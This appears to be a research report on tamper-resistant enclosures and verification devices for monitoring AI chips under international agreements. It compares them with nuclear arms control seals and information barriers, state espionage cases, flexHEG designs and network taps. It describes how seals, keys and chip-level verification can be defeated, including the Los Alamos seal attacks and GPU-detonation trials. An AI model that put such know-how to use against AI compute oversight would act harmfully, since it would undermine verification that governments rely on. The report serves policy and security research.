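| British reading of German naval messages (Ultra) | 1941 | 1974 | Official release |
| Walker ring | 1967 | 1985 | His ex-wife told the FBI |
| Crypto AG under CIA and German ownership | 1970 | 2020 | Leaked CIA history |
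| Typewriter bugs | 1976 | 1985 | Warning from an ally, then a leak to the press |
| Theft of SIM keys | 2010 | 2015 | Snowden's documents |

The victims rarely discovered these operations for themselves. Only the typewriter bugs were found by examining the equipment, and only after a tip. Official records may not survive. GPDel found that Swiss intelligence had destroyed files on its dealings with foreign services as late as 2011 to 2014, in breach of the rules. Miller calls it "exceedingly rare" to see an agency's own history of an entire covert operation.

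The absence of public reports is only weak evidence that governments can't open these enclosures, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a government able to open a certain enclosure would have done so ten times by now, and that each operation had a 5% chance of becoming public. The chance that all ten stayed secret would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Someone who had thought it 50% likely that the government could open the enclosure should therefore lower that estimate to about 37%, which is still too high to be reassuring. If the chance of exposure were 1% per operation, the estimate would fall only to about 47%.

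The list of known operations is also biased towards methods that leave witnesses. The Walker ring needed several people over many years, and Crypto AG needed a whole company. A prover would be in roughly the position of a government with a small laboratory team working on a device in its own country. Such a government would need no agents abroad, and it would have good reason to keep the work quiet, since the device's owner could respond by replacing the device.

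The public record is therefore good evidence that states exploit weak supply chains, careless key handling and disloyal staff, and can hide it for decades, but very weak evidence about whether they can open a Level 4 enclosure. An internal record of a failed attempt, like GCHQ's note about the Pakistani networks, would be much more informative, but none is publicly known for a tamper-responsive enclosure.

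## Seals and trusted electronics in nuclear arms control

Nuclear treaties are the closest precedent for leaving a monitoring device in a rival's hands, and their rules are public. New START, which limited US and Russian deployed nuclear weapons until it expired in February 2026, let each side use radiation detectors at the other's bases. According to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), the host country received the inspectors' detectors, or copies of them, 30 days before an inspection. It could spend eight hours partly dismantling them while an inspector watched, and it stored them between inspections in a building it controlled.

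The older START treaty had similar rules. The US State Department's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment* required the inspecting side to provide one of nearly every item for the host to buy or examine. The treaty's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission also agreed that the host's escort would take the readings.

Inspectors could accept this because the detectors used under New START only counted neutrons, mostly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. Inspectors checked that the count rose near a known radioactive source, but did little or nothing to find out whether someone had tampered with the counter's software.

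### Two demands on one device

A device that measured actual warheads would have to satisfy both governments. The inspector has to know that its readings are true, since the host could keep a secret stockpile by passing off fakes as real warheads. Arms control specialists call this check authentication. The host has to know that the device is safe to use near a weapon and won't record or transmit the weapon's design. Specialists call the host's check certification.

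Each demand makes the other harder to meet. To certify the device, the host wants to open it, perhaps with no inspector present, which would be an ideal opportunity to tamper with it. To authenticate the device, the inspector may want to examine it after the measurement, when it could still contain secrets. No system had met both demands at once after 30 years of research, according to *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019).

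A tamper-responsive enclosure solves only part of this problem. It may keep the host out of a device the host has accepted, but the host is worried about accepting a sealed box of electronics from a rival government. A verification device in an AI data centre would raise the same worry, because it would be close to models and data that the prover wants to keep secret.

### The Los Alamos seal tests

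Inspectors have traditionally relied on tamper-evident seals. A team at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, spent years testing how well they work. *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston and Garcia) reports that the team learned to defeat all 94 seals in one early study. By 2006, the team had closely examined 244 designs, according to *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006). Half of these had critical, high-security uses, and 46 were in use for nuclear safeguards.

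The team counted a seal as defeated if someone could remove it and put it back, or replace it, without detection. All 244 failed. One person could defeat most of them within about two minutes, and none lasted longer than about half an hour.

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to devise a successful attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |
| Time to carry it out | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Tools and supplies for the first attack | $78 | $5 |
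| Cost of each later attack on the same kind of seal | 62 cents | 5 cents |

The times exclude practice, which often took much longer. An extra dollar spent on a seal delayed the attacker by an average of only 0.3 seconds. Electronic seals weren't much better than cheap mechanical ones, partly because inspectors trusted the electronic reader even when the seal showed obvious damage.

Johnston thought seals were still worth using, although some security managers who saw his team's results wondered whether there was any point. About 60% of the attacks had simple, cheap countermeasures, and another 30% had more complicated ones. Many of the countermeasures involved changing how people used the seals, for example by giving inspectors a genuine seal for comparison and disposing of used seals more carefully. But few users wanted to pay for the necessary training, even in high-security work, and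 manufacturers feared that publishing countermeasures would draw attention to their products' weaknesses. In slides from the same year, *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals*, Johnston adds that makers, vendors and users all tend to overestimate how hard their seals are to defeat.

These tests are strong evidence against relying on an ordinary seal, because a state could easily afford every attack in the table. They are weaker evidence against a seal that a well-trained inspector examines closely, and the designs tested are now at least 20 years old. But Vavrek and colleagues still assumed in 2024 that a host government could defeat most seals, locks and passwords without detection.

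Johnston's proposed replacement resembles a small tamper-responsive device. His prototypes store a secret code when the inspector installs them and erase it if they detect an intrusion. The inspector later asks for the code, and an intruder has a 1 in 65,536 chance of guessing a two-byte code. An ordinary seal, by contrast, has to preserve evidence of an intrusion until the inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to hide the evidence. One prototype cost less than $8 in parts. Inspectors also have to report the code to headquarters, so they can't pretend to have checked the seal. However, Johnston reports no independent attempts to break the prototypes.

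### How the IAEA uses seals and cameras

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert material from power stations and other civilian sites to make weapons. It uses seals and cameras, a practice known as containment and surveillance (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). Inspectors measure the nuclear material, then put it in a tamper-evident container, in view of an IAEA camera, or both. If there is no sign that anyone has touched the material, inspectors can rely on their earlier measurement and visit less often.

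The agency also leaves radiation detectors and item counters running unattended, especially in places unsafe for people. It protects this equipment with tamper-evident devices, authenticates the data and tests the instruments with calibration materials. Vavrek and colleagues add that inspectors often leave equipment in locked cabinets at nuclear plants and depend on tags, seals and video cameras to detect tampering.

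This is probably the nearest working equivalent to a verification device, but it is an easier case. Most of the host countries have far fewer resources than the leading AI powers, and the inspectors can measure the material again if a seal breaks or a camera fails.

Vavrek and colleagues suggest another way to check equipment that has been in a host's custody. Before handing a detector over, the inspector runs it with a secret, random series of settings and records the results. When the detector comes back, the inspector repeats the series. Radiation is random, so the two sets of results won't match exactly, but a statistical test can show whether they differ by more than chance would explain. In a laboratory demonstration, the method detected both simple kinds of tampering the researchers tried. It assumes the host can't undo its changes before returning the detector, which would be hard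 to ensure for a device that never leaves the host's building.

### Information barriers

US-Russian treaties have mostly counted missiles and bombers, not warheads (Yan and Glaser, 2015, *Nuclear Warhead Verification*). A treaty that limited all warheads would require inspectors to check individual warheads. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) describe the difficulty as convincing someone that an object is a nuclear weapon without telling them anything else about it.

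Since the early 1990s, researchers have worked on information barriers, which process the sensitive radiation measurements internally and show the inspector only whether the object passed. Some barriers check for agreed attributes, such as a minimum amount of plutonium. Others compare the object with a template, a measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps because the inspector picked it at random from a deployed missile. The template is secret, so the system also has to store it securely.

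Template systems can work with little data. The best known is the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), from Sandia National Laboratories. Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, report that it identifies an object from 16 numbers, each a count of gamma rays in one energy range. TRIS developed from equipment that the US weapons plant Pantex has used since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium components in closed containers.

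Kütt and Glaser's own system, which uses 12 ranges, shows how the comparison works. If *T*ᵢ is the template's count in range *i* and *M*ᵢ is the new measurement, the system calculates

χ² = Σ (*M*ᵢ − *T*ᵢ)² / *T*ᵢ

and accepts the object if the result is below an agreed limit. In an invented example with three ranges, the template has 400 counts in each. A genuine warhead that gives 410, 395 and 395 scores about 0.4, while a fake that gives 480, 400 and 320 scores 32.

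The calculation is easy, but it is hard to show that the machine performs only this calculation. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) points out that an information barrier moves the problem of trust from the warhead to the electronics, where a hidden function could leak secrets to the inspector or pass a fake warhead as real.

Most of the early US systems were too complicated for anyone to rule this out. One of them, the Attribute Measurement System, served an initiative by the US, Russia and the IAEA. It used four computers to collect data and a fifth to combine the results. A later version ran Windows XP, although its barrier was a simple 8-bit chip with custom software.

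The UK-Norway Initiative, launched in 2007, was the first attempt by a nuclear-armed state and a state without nuclear weapons to develop a barrier together. Its first prototype detected cobalt-60, a stand-in for weapon material, and its second was designed to measure the ratio of two forms of plutonium. The two countries published the circuit diagrams and software, but publishing a design doesn't show that a particular chip matches it, and the processor was an ordinary commercial microcontroller.

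### Can anyone prove that a chip is clean?

There is still no accepted way to prove that a modern electronic system has no hidden functions or weaknesses. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) write that current inspection techniques can't confirm that millions of transistors, with features of around 50 nanometres, contain no undeclared logic. They cite Yan and Glaser's 2015 review for this, but the judgement still seems current. Vavrek and colleagues also called authentication an open problem in 2024.

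Even if a chip has no backdoor, a government that suspects its rival needs some way to check.

Kütt and Glaser tried to make checking easier by using a 1970s processor, the MOS 6502, in an Apple IIe home computer. The 6502 has only 4,237 transistors and too little computing power to hide much, and enthusiasts have reconstructed its whole circuit from photographs. It is also implausible that someone making home computer chips 40 years ago would have planted a flaw to cheat on inspections nobody had yet planned. The system could detect subtle differences between laboratory radiation sources in two to three minutes. Factories still make the 6502, but new chips would not have the advantage of having been made before the processor was used in inspections.

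Kowitt and colleagues object that an old computer still runs software, which someone has to authenticate. Their device has no processor or software. It consists of about 500 common parts, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to X-ray or test individually. Only 15 of them carry the sensitive signal.

The device sends neutrons through an object and counts how many arrive in two agreed time windows. Uranium-235 strongly absorbs neutrons with the energy of those that arrive in one window, so more uranium-235 means fewer counts in that window relative to the other. A foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam keeps the inspector from working out the object's composition from the counts. In the test, the ratio of counts between the two windows was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for a depleted uranium fake, a difference about six times the measurement uncertainty.

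| System | Method | Processor |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute Measurement System | Attributes | Intel 386 and 486 |
| TRIS | Template | 586-class |
| UK-Norway Initiative | Attributes | 8-bit microcontroller |
| Kütt and Glaser | Template | MOS 6502 |
| Kowitt and colleagues | Template | None |

Simple parts reduce the work of checking but don't eliminate it. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could substitute a malicious component during manufacture or shipping, and they haven't yet addressed the neutron detector, the power supply or the cables. They also tested simple metal plates, not realistic warhead shapes. Some changes to what the device measures would require rebuilding part of the circuit.

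Philippe and d'Errico (2020), in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, propose a sensor that needs no trusted electronics because its sensing material is meant to produce data that nobody can fake. So far they have only demonstrated the principle.

### Opening some units and using the rest

The host can also check equipment by taking some of it apart. In the procedure that Kowitt and colleagues describe, the inspecting side supplies *n* identical copies. The host destroys all but two while examining them, and the two sides use the remaining pair for the inspection. The inspecting side can't predict which copies will survive, so it risks detection if it alters any of them. Kowitt and colleagues put the chance of missing a substitution at 2/[*n*(*n* − 1)], or 1 in 45 for ten copies, which applies if the cheat needs both surviving copies to be altered.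 If one altered copy is enough, it has a 1 in 5 chance of surviving among ten.

This procedure could help meet the host's need to look inside equipment that has a tamper-responsive enclosure. The host could open the spare units before anyone loads keys into them, and leave the working unit closed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes similar random checks for security hardware on AI chips.

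Destroying spares to examine them protects the host from what the inspecting side may have built in, but only if the examination can detect it. It doesn't protect the inspector from what the host later does to the surviving units, so the inspector still needs an enclosure, surveillance or a way to take the device back and examine it.

### Why imperfect equipment was good enough

Arms control treaties have worked reasonably well even though their seals and detectors were far from perfect. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest verification system of each type: IAEA inspections with expanded powers, the later US-Russian missile treaties and the worldwide network that detects nuclear tests. These systems faced at most a few known attempts at serious violations and detected all of them. However, this record would not include undetected violations.

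The treaties relied on several overlapping measures rather than any single device. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* describes a verifiable treaty as an "interlocking web" of rules that makes cheating harder, more expensive or quicker to detect. Governments had to declare what they owned and where it was, so a cheat had to keep a detailed false story consistent for years. Inspectors chose sites at short notice, and intelligence agencies compared the declarations with satellite images and reports from spies.

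Monitoring at missile factories shows how these layers worked together. The US and the Soviet Union each sent about 30 people to live near certain factories on the other's territory (three factories in total) and watch what came out. They checked large vehicles at a few permitted exits, sometimes with X-rays, and used sensors or cameras to watch the fence. The US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol* lists gate seals and data authentication devices among the equipment. Defeating a gate seal would have helped a host little, because it still had to get a missile past the monitors and hide it from satellites.

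The worst failures occurred at secret sites, where there was no equipment to defeat. The IAEA's earlier system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed the secret ones. Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite inspections, and governments then greatly strengthened the system.

Inspections also need the host's continuing consent. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2024), Russia blocked inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty six months later. Better equipment would not have prevented this, though the refusal was at least visible.

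Information barriers have never been used under these conditions. According to Kowitt and colleagues, no state has yet tried to verify the dismantlement of warheads under an agreement with another state. Seals, cameras and simple detectors have been used in practice, but the more sophisticated electronics have been tried only in laboratory tests and exercises.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

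Uranium and plutonium are rare and emit radiation, and inspectors can find stray particles by wiping a cloth over a surface. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that inspectors in an AI data centre, by contrast, would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted computations from prohibited ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that experts from different countries can independently check a physical measurement of a weapon, but have no equally accepted way to tell whether an AI system will cause harm.

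A verifier monitoring chips would depend much more on its device than the IAEA does on its seals. Inspectors can still weigh the uranium after a seal fails, but if a prover extracts the device's key and signs false reports, the verifier may have nothing left to measure unless it has kept an independent record of what the chips did.

A verification device for AI chips would also have a harder job than a warhead detector, because it would have to process data from the chips and sign reports for years with nobody watching. A warhead detector runs for minutes or hours with inspectors nearby, and it can work by comparing 12 numbers or by counting neutrons using 500 parts. A 6502 processor could not handle the data from AI chips fast enough, but simple electronics may still be useful for part of the work, such as measuring a data centre's power consumption.

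Baker is more optimistic, arguing that with substantial preparation, the main foreseeable problems of verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than ones that nuclear arms control managed. The preparation includes developing secure, private and affordable ways to inspect AI chips, which is much of what nuclear researchers have struggled to do for warheads. Baker, Kulp and colleagues later wrote in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that states could probably get around verification built into or attached to AI chips until research had progressed substantially. They therefore propose combining it with whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence, which need much less new technology and would still work if a prover got into the device.

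## Proposed enclosures for AI verification devices

The most detailed plan for putting verification into AI chips is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Each AI chip would be sealed in an enclosure with its own verification device, a small computer that checks how the owner uses the chip. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, commissioned a three-part report on the plan, published in April 2025. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) explains the general idea, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers the engineering.

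### The guarantee processor

The small computer, or guarantee processor, reads the data and instructions that pass in and out of the AI chip and checks them against an agreed rule. It then signs a certificate with a private key. The certificate might state only that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train, so that the verifier learns nothing else about the model. The processor also needs to repeat a sample of the chip's work to check it. Petrie and Aarne suggest making the processor about as powerful as one of the 192 main computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, or roughly half a percent of the chip's capacity.

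Ideally the processor would control the only route by which data can reach the AI chip, an arrangement called an interlock. The verifier could then treat the AI chip as a black box and wouldn't have to trust the chip's reports about itself. Petrie and Aarne think outside developers could most easily build an interlock by replacing the network interface controller, the component that connects a server to the rest of the data centre.

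The interlock is useful for counting the computation in a large training run, which uses thousands of chips. Because each chip appears to be doing ordinary arithmetic, each interlock keeps a log with a separate entry for every chip that contributed to its data, and attaches the log to whatever it sends. If an entry in the log is higher than the receiving interlock's own entry for that chip, the receiving interlock raises its own entry to match.

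Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. The log lists 2,000 operations for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. If the interlocks passed on only a running total, A would add its own 2,000 to the 3,000 that B reported and get 5,000. For a million chips, the log would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that AI chips routinely exchange.

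The operation count is wrong if someone brings in the results of an earlier computation as if they were ordinary training data. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring either an auditor to vouch for outside data or a waiting period before the chips can use it. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month wait, reaching 10²⁷ by chaining runs together would take at least 30 months.

The two governments could change the rules later, but the processor would accept an update only if enough of the agreed parties had signed it. The processor could also disable the AI chip if the owner failed to install regular updates, for example every three months.

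Both governments would have to trust the processor itself. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing its design and checking it against scans of randomly chosen chips. They also suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and settling any difference in their results by vote. They admit that a state involved in designing or making the hardware could introduce subtle flaws that would be very hard to rule out. OpenTitan, an open security chip design, is one possible starting point. Researchers extracted secrets from FPGA versions of it in 2025, so a processor based on it would still depend on the enclosure to keep laboratory equipment away.

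### Chip, board, tray or rack

The enclosure could surround a single chip or something much larger.

| Boundary | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | The manufacturer can add it early in the supply chain | Data is exposed as soon as it leaves the chip |
| Circuit board | The chip's memory is inside too | Designers have to adapt it to each type of board |
| Tray or rack | Standard dimensions make it quicker to design and install | One break-in exposes many chips, and repairs are difficult |
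| Data centre | The hardware needs few changes | Protection depends mainly on guards, cameras and inspections |

Petrie and Aarne mention the data centre only as an extreme example, but other proposals rely on it.

The boundary also determines how much data the device has to encrypt. The teams that attacked Intel and AMD servers in 2025 did so where data left the processor for its memory. Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost of encrypting and authenticating data on Nvidia's older H100 chip, which can do about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second. At roughly 75 operations per byte, the share of the chip's computing power needed is

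75 × bytes per second / (1.98 × 10¹⁵).

| Connection | Data per second | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Chip to its memory | about 3,000 GB | 11% |
| Chip to neighbouring chips | 900 GB | 3% |
| Chip to the wider network | 128 GB | 0.5% |

An enclosure around the bare chip would leave all three connections exposed. One around a whole rack might leave only the last exposed, so much less data would need to be encrypted. Dedicated circuits could reduce the encryption overhead in either case.

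However, a larger enclosure is harder to keep working. Suppose, for illustration, that each chip has a 5% chance of failing in a given year. After one year, a sealed tray of four chips would have a 19% chance of containing at least one failed chip, and a sealed rack of 72 would have a chance of over 97%. After five years, about 16 of the 72 chips would have failed.

Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips, as solid-state drives include spare memory. Spares are easier to include in a rack whose chips connect through central switches than in the grid layout of Google's AI chips, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between the others.

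### Erasing, reporting or destroying

How the enclosure should react to tampering depends on what the agreement is supposed to guarantee. If the verifier only needs trustworthy reports about past use, the enclosure can erase its keys. The verifier also has to find out that the keys were erased, so each device would regularly send an "all OK" signal, and someone would investigate any device that stopped sending it.

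Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure could be enough for AI verification. A government that wanted to hide a large training run would have to tamper with many devices, and random inspections would probably find some of them. This argument doesn't apply to a single verification device that reports on a whole data centre, because a government that extracted its key could falsify all of its reports.

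Guaranteeing future behaviour is harder. A government that openly abandons the agreement won't care about leaving traces, so the enclosure would have to disable the AI chip permanently before anyone could remove the controls. Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to do this. Excess voltage could destroy important circuits and would require only small changes to existing hardware. Antifuses spread throughout the chip might be more effective, but the chip's designer would have to include them from the start. A thin layer of heat-producing material on the chip is a more experimental option.

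Key-generating enclosures are less suited to disabling AI chips. Losing the key stops a chip only if the key protects something the chip can't run without, such as its firmware. Chips of one type might all need the same firmware, so one leaked copy could bring them all back into use.

A government might also worry that a rival could sabotage its data centres using the disabling mechanism. Petrie and colleagues would keep the alarm and the destructive response completely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger them remotely. That reduces the risk of sabotage but doesn't protect the owner from false alarms.

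### Why AI chips are harder to enclose than an HSM

Heat is the most obvious problem. An Nvidia B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts, so a rack of 72 could give off about 86 kilowatts. A sensor layer between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat well, while one around the cooler needs openings.

For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through a metal foam that leaves no straight path into the enclosure, and using radio waves to check that the foam hasn't changed. One desktop fan caused false alarms in Shaygan Tabar and colleagues' radio system, so a server full of fans would probably be much harder to monitor this way. For liquid cooling, a sealed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside. Petrie and Aarne present these as options, not as tested designs.

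AI servers also break down often. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100 chips stopped 466 times in 54 days, almost nine times a day. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware problems. Not every fault requires a technician to open a server, but frequent repairs would give a prover many legitimate reasons to handle the equipment. Petrie and Aarne therefore include maintenance procedures in their research plan.

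A false-alarm rate that would be excellent for one HSM could be unacceptable for a large data centre. If each enclosure raised a false alarm once in 1,000 years on average, 100,000 of them would produce about two a week. Each false alarm might destroy an expensive chip, and the verifier would have to decide whether the cause was an accident or tampering.

The device can't cost much either. Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers would normally accept an extra 1–2%, perhaps 5% if regulations required it, and 20% if senior leaders strongly supported the plan.

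AI chips have the advantage of a short working life. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) assumes that they last about three years, with a new generation every two. If each generation fixed the known flaws of the last, attackers would have to keep finding new ones. They would also have less time to defeat each device than if it stayed in service for a decade.

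Introducing a new design would also take years. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to add the hardware to all the leading chips. Older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become too weak for frontier AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. This delay is why Petrie and Aarne are interested in adding the hardware to existing chips.

O'Gara and colleagues note that much of the research on hardware security concerns smartcards and other low-power chips. Nobody had extensively tested the existing protections on the high-performance chips used to train AI. They suggest starting those tests with FPGAs if chipmakers won't cooperate. Their group included Vincent Immler, who helped develop the key-generating cover, so they knew the newer enclosures well. The record of IBM's modules is therefore weak evidence of how well an enclosure would hold up with coolant and fast data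 cables running through its walls.

### Could the enclosure resist a state?

Petrie and colleagues aim for an enclosure that resists even highly motivated nation states. Petrie and Aarne write that the best existing enclosures are very hard to defeat according to the public literature, but that states can probably defeat them anyway. They find it difficult to estimate what each additional device would cost the attacker.

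This judgement is consistent with the public record, which contains no break of a Level 4 enclosure on which to base a cost estimate.

The effort needed to defeat each device matters a great deal for flexHEG. A government might need to open only one enclosure to steal an AI model, but thousands or even millions to remove a limit on its chips. If each took an expert several weeks, opening that many could be impractical even for a state. A class break, in which one successful attack makes the rest easy, would remove most of that protection.

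The research plan reflects these doubts. Petrie and Aarne describe an outside project that would cost $10–100 million and start with a tamper-evident enclosure. They estimate that adapting existing methods would take 2 to 10 person-years, compared with 10 to 40 for designing the guarantee processor. An enclosure that could withstand an openly hostile state might need a separate project, and they think governments with access to classified research may be better able to judge whether it's feasible.

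O'Gara and colleagues consider protection against tampering essential for every kind of hardware-based verification. They call something "tamper-proof" only if no relevant attacker has the ability and budget to defeat it. To get closer to that standard, they propose several detection and response systems that can trigger one another, so that an attacker can't study them separately. They would also extend the FIPS 140 requirements to cover AI hardware, including its side channels. They think inspections and cameras could help, but they prefer to prevent tampering because inspections can only be so thorough.

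### How long would it take?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives rough estimates for designing and introducing a wide range of mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Feasibility | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Joint monitoring of a data centre's perimeter and entrances | High | under 2 years |
| Tamper-evident chips | High | 1–5 years |
| "Tamper-proof" chips | Medium | 1–5 years |
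| Complete flexHEG design | Medium | 2–5 years |

"High" means they know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means fewer than 200 experts could probably make the necessary advances in a year.

Their "tamper-proof" chip is one that loses its capabilities if someone breaks its enclosure. That is an ordinary tamper-responsive design and falls well short of O'Gara and colleagues' definition. The one-to-five-year estimate is therefore for building a chip that reacts to an intrusion, not one that would detect everything a state might try.

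Scher and Thiergart assume political support comparable to the American response to the September 11 attacks. They call their assumptions "very optimistic" and have low confidence in most of their figures. They count the years from the start of a serious effort, so their estimates don't imply that such chips will be ready by 2029.

Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for a wave of data-centre construction. They thought two to four years might be enough if the hardware was easy to add to existing systems; otherwise, deployment would have to wait until chipmakers included it in new products. Software using confidential computing could be available sooner, but Nvidia doesn't promise that it will withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Petrie and Aarne would use it between rival governments only as a stopgap, together with other evidence.

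### Verification without trusted chips

Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors can often make up for missing technology. One of their favoured methods is to divide a data centre into small groups of chips, say 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions, because sending text uses very little data, but the groups couldn't efficiently train a large model together.

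If the groups were training a model with 400 billion parameters and had to exchange two bytes for each parameter, each exchange would be 800 gigabytes and take almost two hours over a connection of one gigabit a second. Training requires many such exchanges. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras without seeing any of the owner's software. But researchers keep finding ways to train models over slower connections, so the limit might have to fall over time.

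A more ambitious design from 2026 also doesn't need a complex chip that both governments have to trust. It splits the light in the optical fibres that connect a group of AI servers to the outside, so that a monitoring device called a network tap gets a copy of all the traffic. The prover keeps the data, and the tap sends the verifier only hashes, which are short fingerprints that don't reveal the data but would change if anyone altered it.

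Later the verifier chooses some of the hashes at random, and the prover has to supply the matching data to an isolated set of computers in its own building. Each government has its own computers there, which repeat the AI work, check whether it followed the rules and compare their answers. The prover sees everything that goes out to the verifier. The only parts that both sides have to trust are simple optical components, such as fibre splitters and one-way links, which either side can take away to examine.

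The verifier needs to check only a random sample of the records. If 300 sampled records all pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the records are false.

Supporters of network taps argue that complex chips are hard to check for hidden functions, as nuclear researchers found, and that publishing the design of a guarantee processor doesn't solve this problem. New chips also take years to develop, whereas taps could use existing types of equipment and might be ready in weeks or months. They doubt that any enclosure will soon give full assurance against a state whose capabilities are unknown, so they would rely on cameras, sensors and perhaps guards to protect the equipment.

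Ammann and Dalrymple, who helped write flexHEG, make the opposite case in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*. They argue that verification is hard to make secure enough unless it is built into the hardware, because there are otherwise many cheap ways to interfere with it. The paper mainly criticises software-only methods, so its argument is weaker against taps under constant guard.

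They also call zero-knowledge proofs "egregiously expensive" for AI. These proofs show that a computation was correct without revealing the private data, and the network-tap design might eventually use them in place of its isolated computers. Each proof takes a lot of computation, but a verifier needs to check only a sample. The proof system zkLLM takes about 803 seconds of GPU time per proof for a 13-billion-parameter model, so ten GPUs could produce about 1,100 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.3% of that day's requests broke the rules. Proofs for the largest models would take much longer.

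FlexHEG has a clearer advantage in enforcement, because a flexHEG device might be able to stop the chips from working, while network taps can only reveal a violation. Taps also miss any data that leaves by another route, and they can't monitor a data centre the verifier doesn't know about. FlexHEG has a similar gap wherever a government has chips without the new hardware.

The two designs overlap despite this dispute. Petrie and Aarne also want inspections, intelligence gathering and protection for whistleblowers, and they consider cameras and seals a practical first step. The network-tap design in effect makes the building the enclosure and has people watch it, so the prover must accept permanent monitoring inside its data centres. If it won't, the taps lose their main protection, and an enclosure alone would have to hold out against a state. Petrie and Aarne doubt that existing enclosures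 can do this.

Baker and colleagues' layered scheme reduces the dependence on any one of these methods. Scher and Thiergart describe one part of it, in which the owner keeps a register of what its chips do and the verifier tries to confirm enough entries to rule out a large secret project. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verifier can account for 7 million of them, the remaining 200,000 are too few for a forbidden training run that needs 1 million.

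The verifier would check the register partly by rerunning some of the work in a data centre that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". The paired computers in the network-tap design are one attempt to solve this problem, since each government would have to trust only its own.

### What people have built

Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that measures an AI chip's power consumption in fine detail. These measurements are a useful check because they are hard to fake without altering the hardware, but the prototype tests the monitoring, not the enclosure.

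Another project tested physical destruction as a response to tampering. BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), the write-up of a conference talk, reports eight trials with small explosive charges on an older data-centre GPU. Four destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and the other three left it intact or had no clear effect. The write-up calls the method reliable and suitable for immediate use, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

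The project hadn't yet connected the charges to a tamper detector or developed certified packaging to make them safe to handle. A government would also have to allow explosives that a rival had helped to design into its data centres. Two philanthropies, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Good Forever Foundation, funded the work.

At least one company, TamperSec, is trying to sell enclosures for AI hardware. According to a job notice that jonathan h posted on the forum LessWrong, the company was hiring an engineer to design sensor layers that detect tampering, and its product prevents even nanometre-scale changes to AI chips. The claim about the product is very strong, and a job notice is weak evidence for it. Another team reports in a PL Network directory entry that it has demonstrated prototypes of open, tamper-proof computing hardware at the AI Security Forum and elsewhere, and raised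 philanthropic seed funding.

Petrie and colleagues expected companies' desire to protect their models, together with US export controls, to drive much of the development. In January 2025 the US government announced export rules that would have required strict security at some overseas data centres from 2026. The Commerce Department said in May 2025 that it would rescind them, which removed that incentive.

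Commercial demand remains, and Petrie and Aarne expected it to produce better tamper resistance without a treaty. But a company that buys an enclosure to protect its AI model from thieves may only need it to resist an intruder for a few hours, until guards arrive, much less time than a verifier needs.

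## What the cases imply between rival governments

Nobody has publicly tested an enclosure that stood for years in a rival government's building. The nearest evidence comes from attacks on products made for banks, shops and data centres. The table lists the most damaging published attack on each type. It leaves out the known state operations because none of them penetrated a tamper-responsive enclosure.

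| Protection | Certificate or test | Best public attack | Access and cost | Physical? | Spreads to other units? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 4758, potted mesh | FIPS 140-1 Level 4 | Keys extracted through the banking software | 20 minutes, one employee's permissions, about $1,000 | No | Yes, until IBM revised the software |
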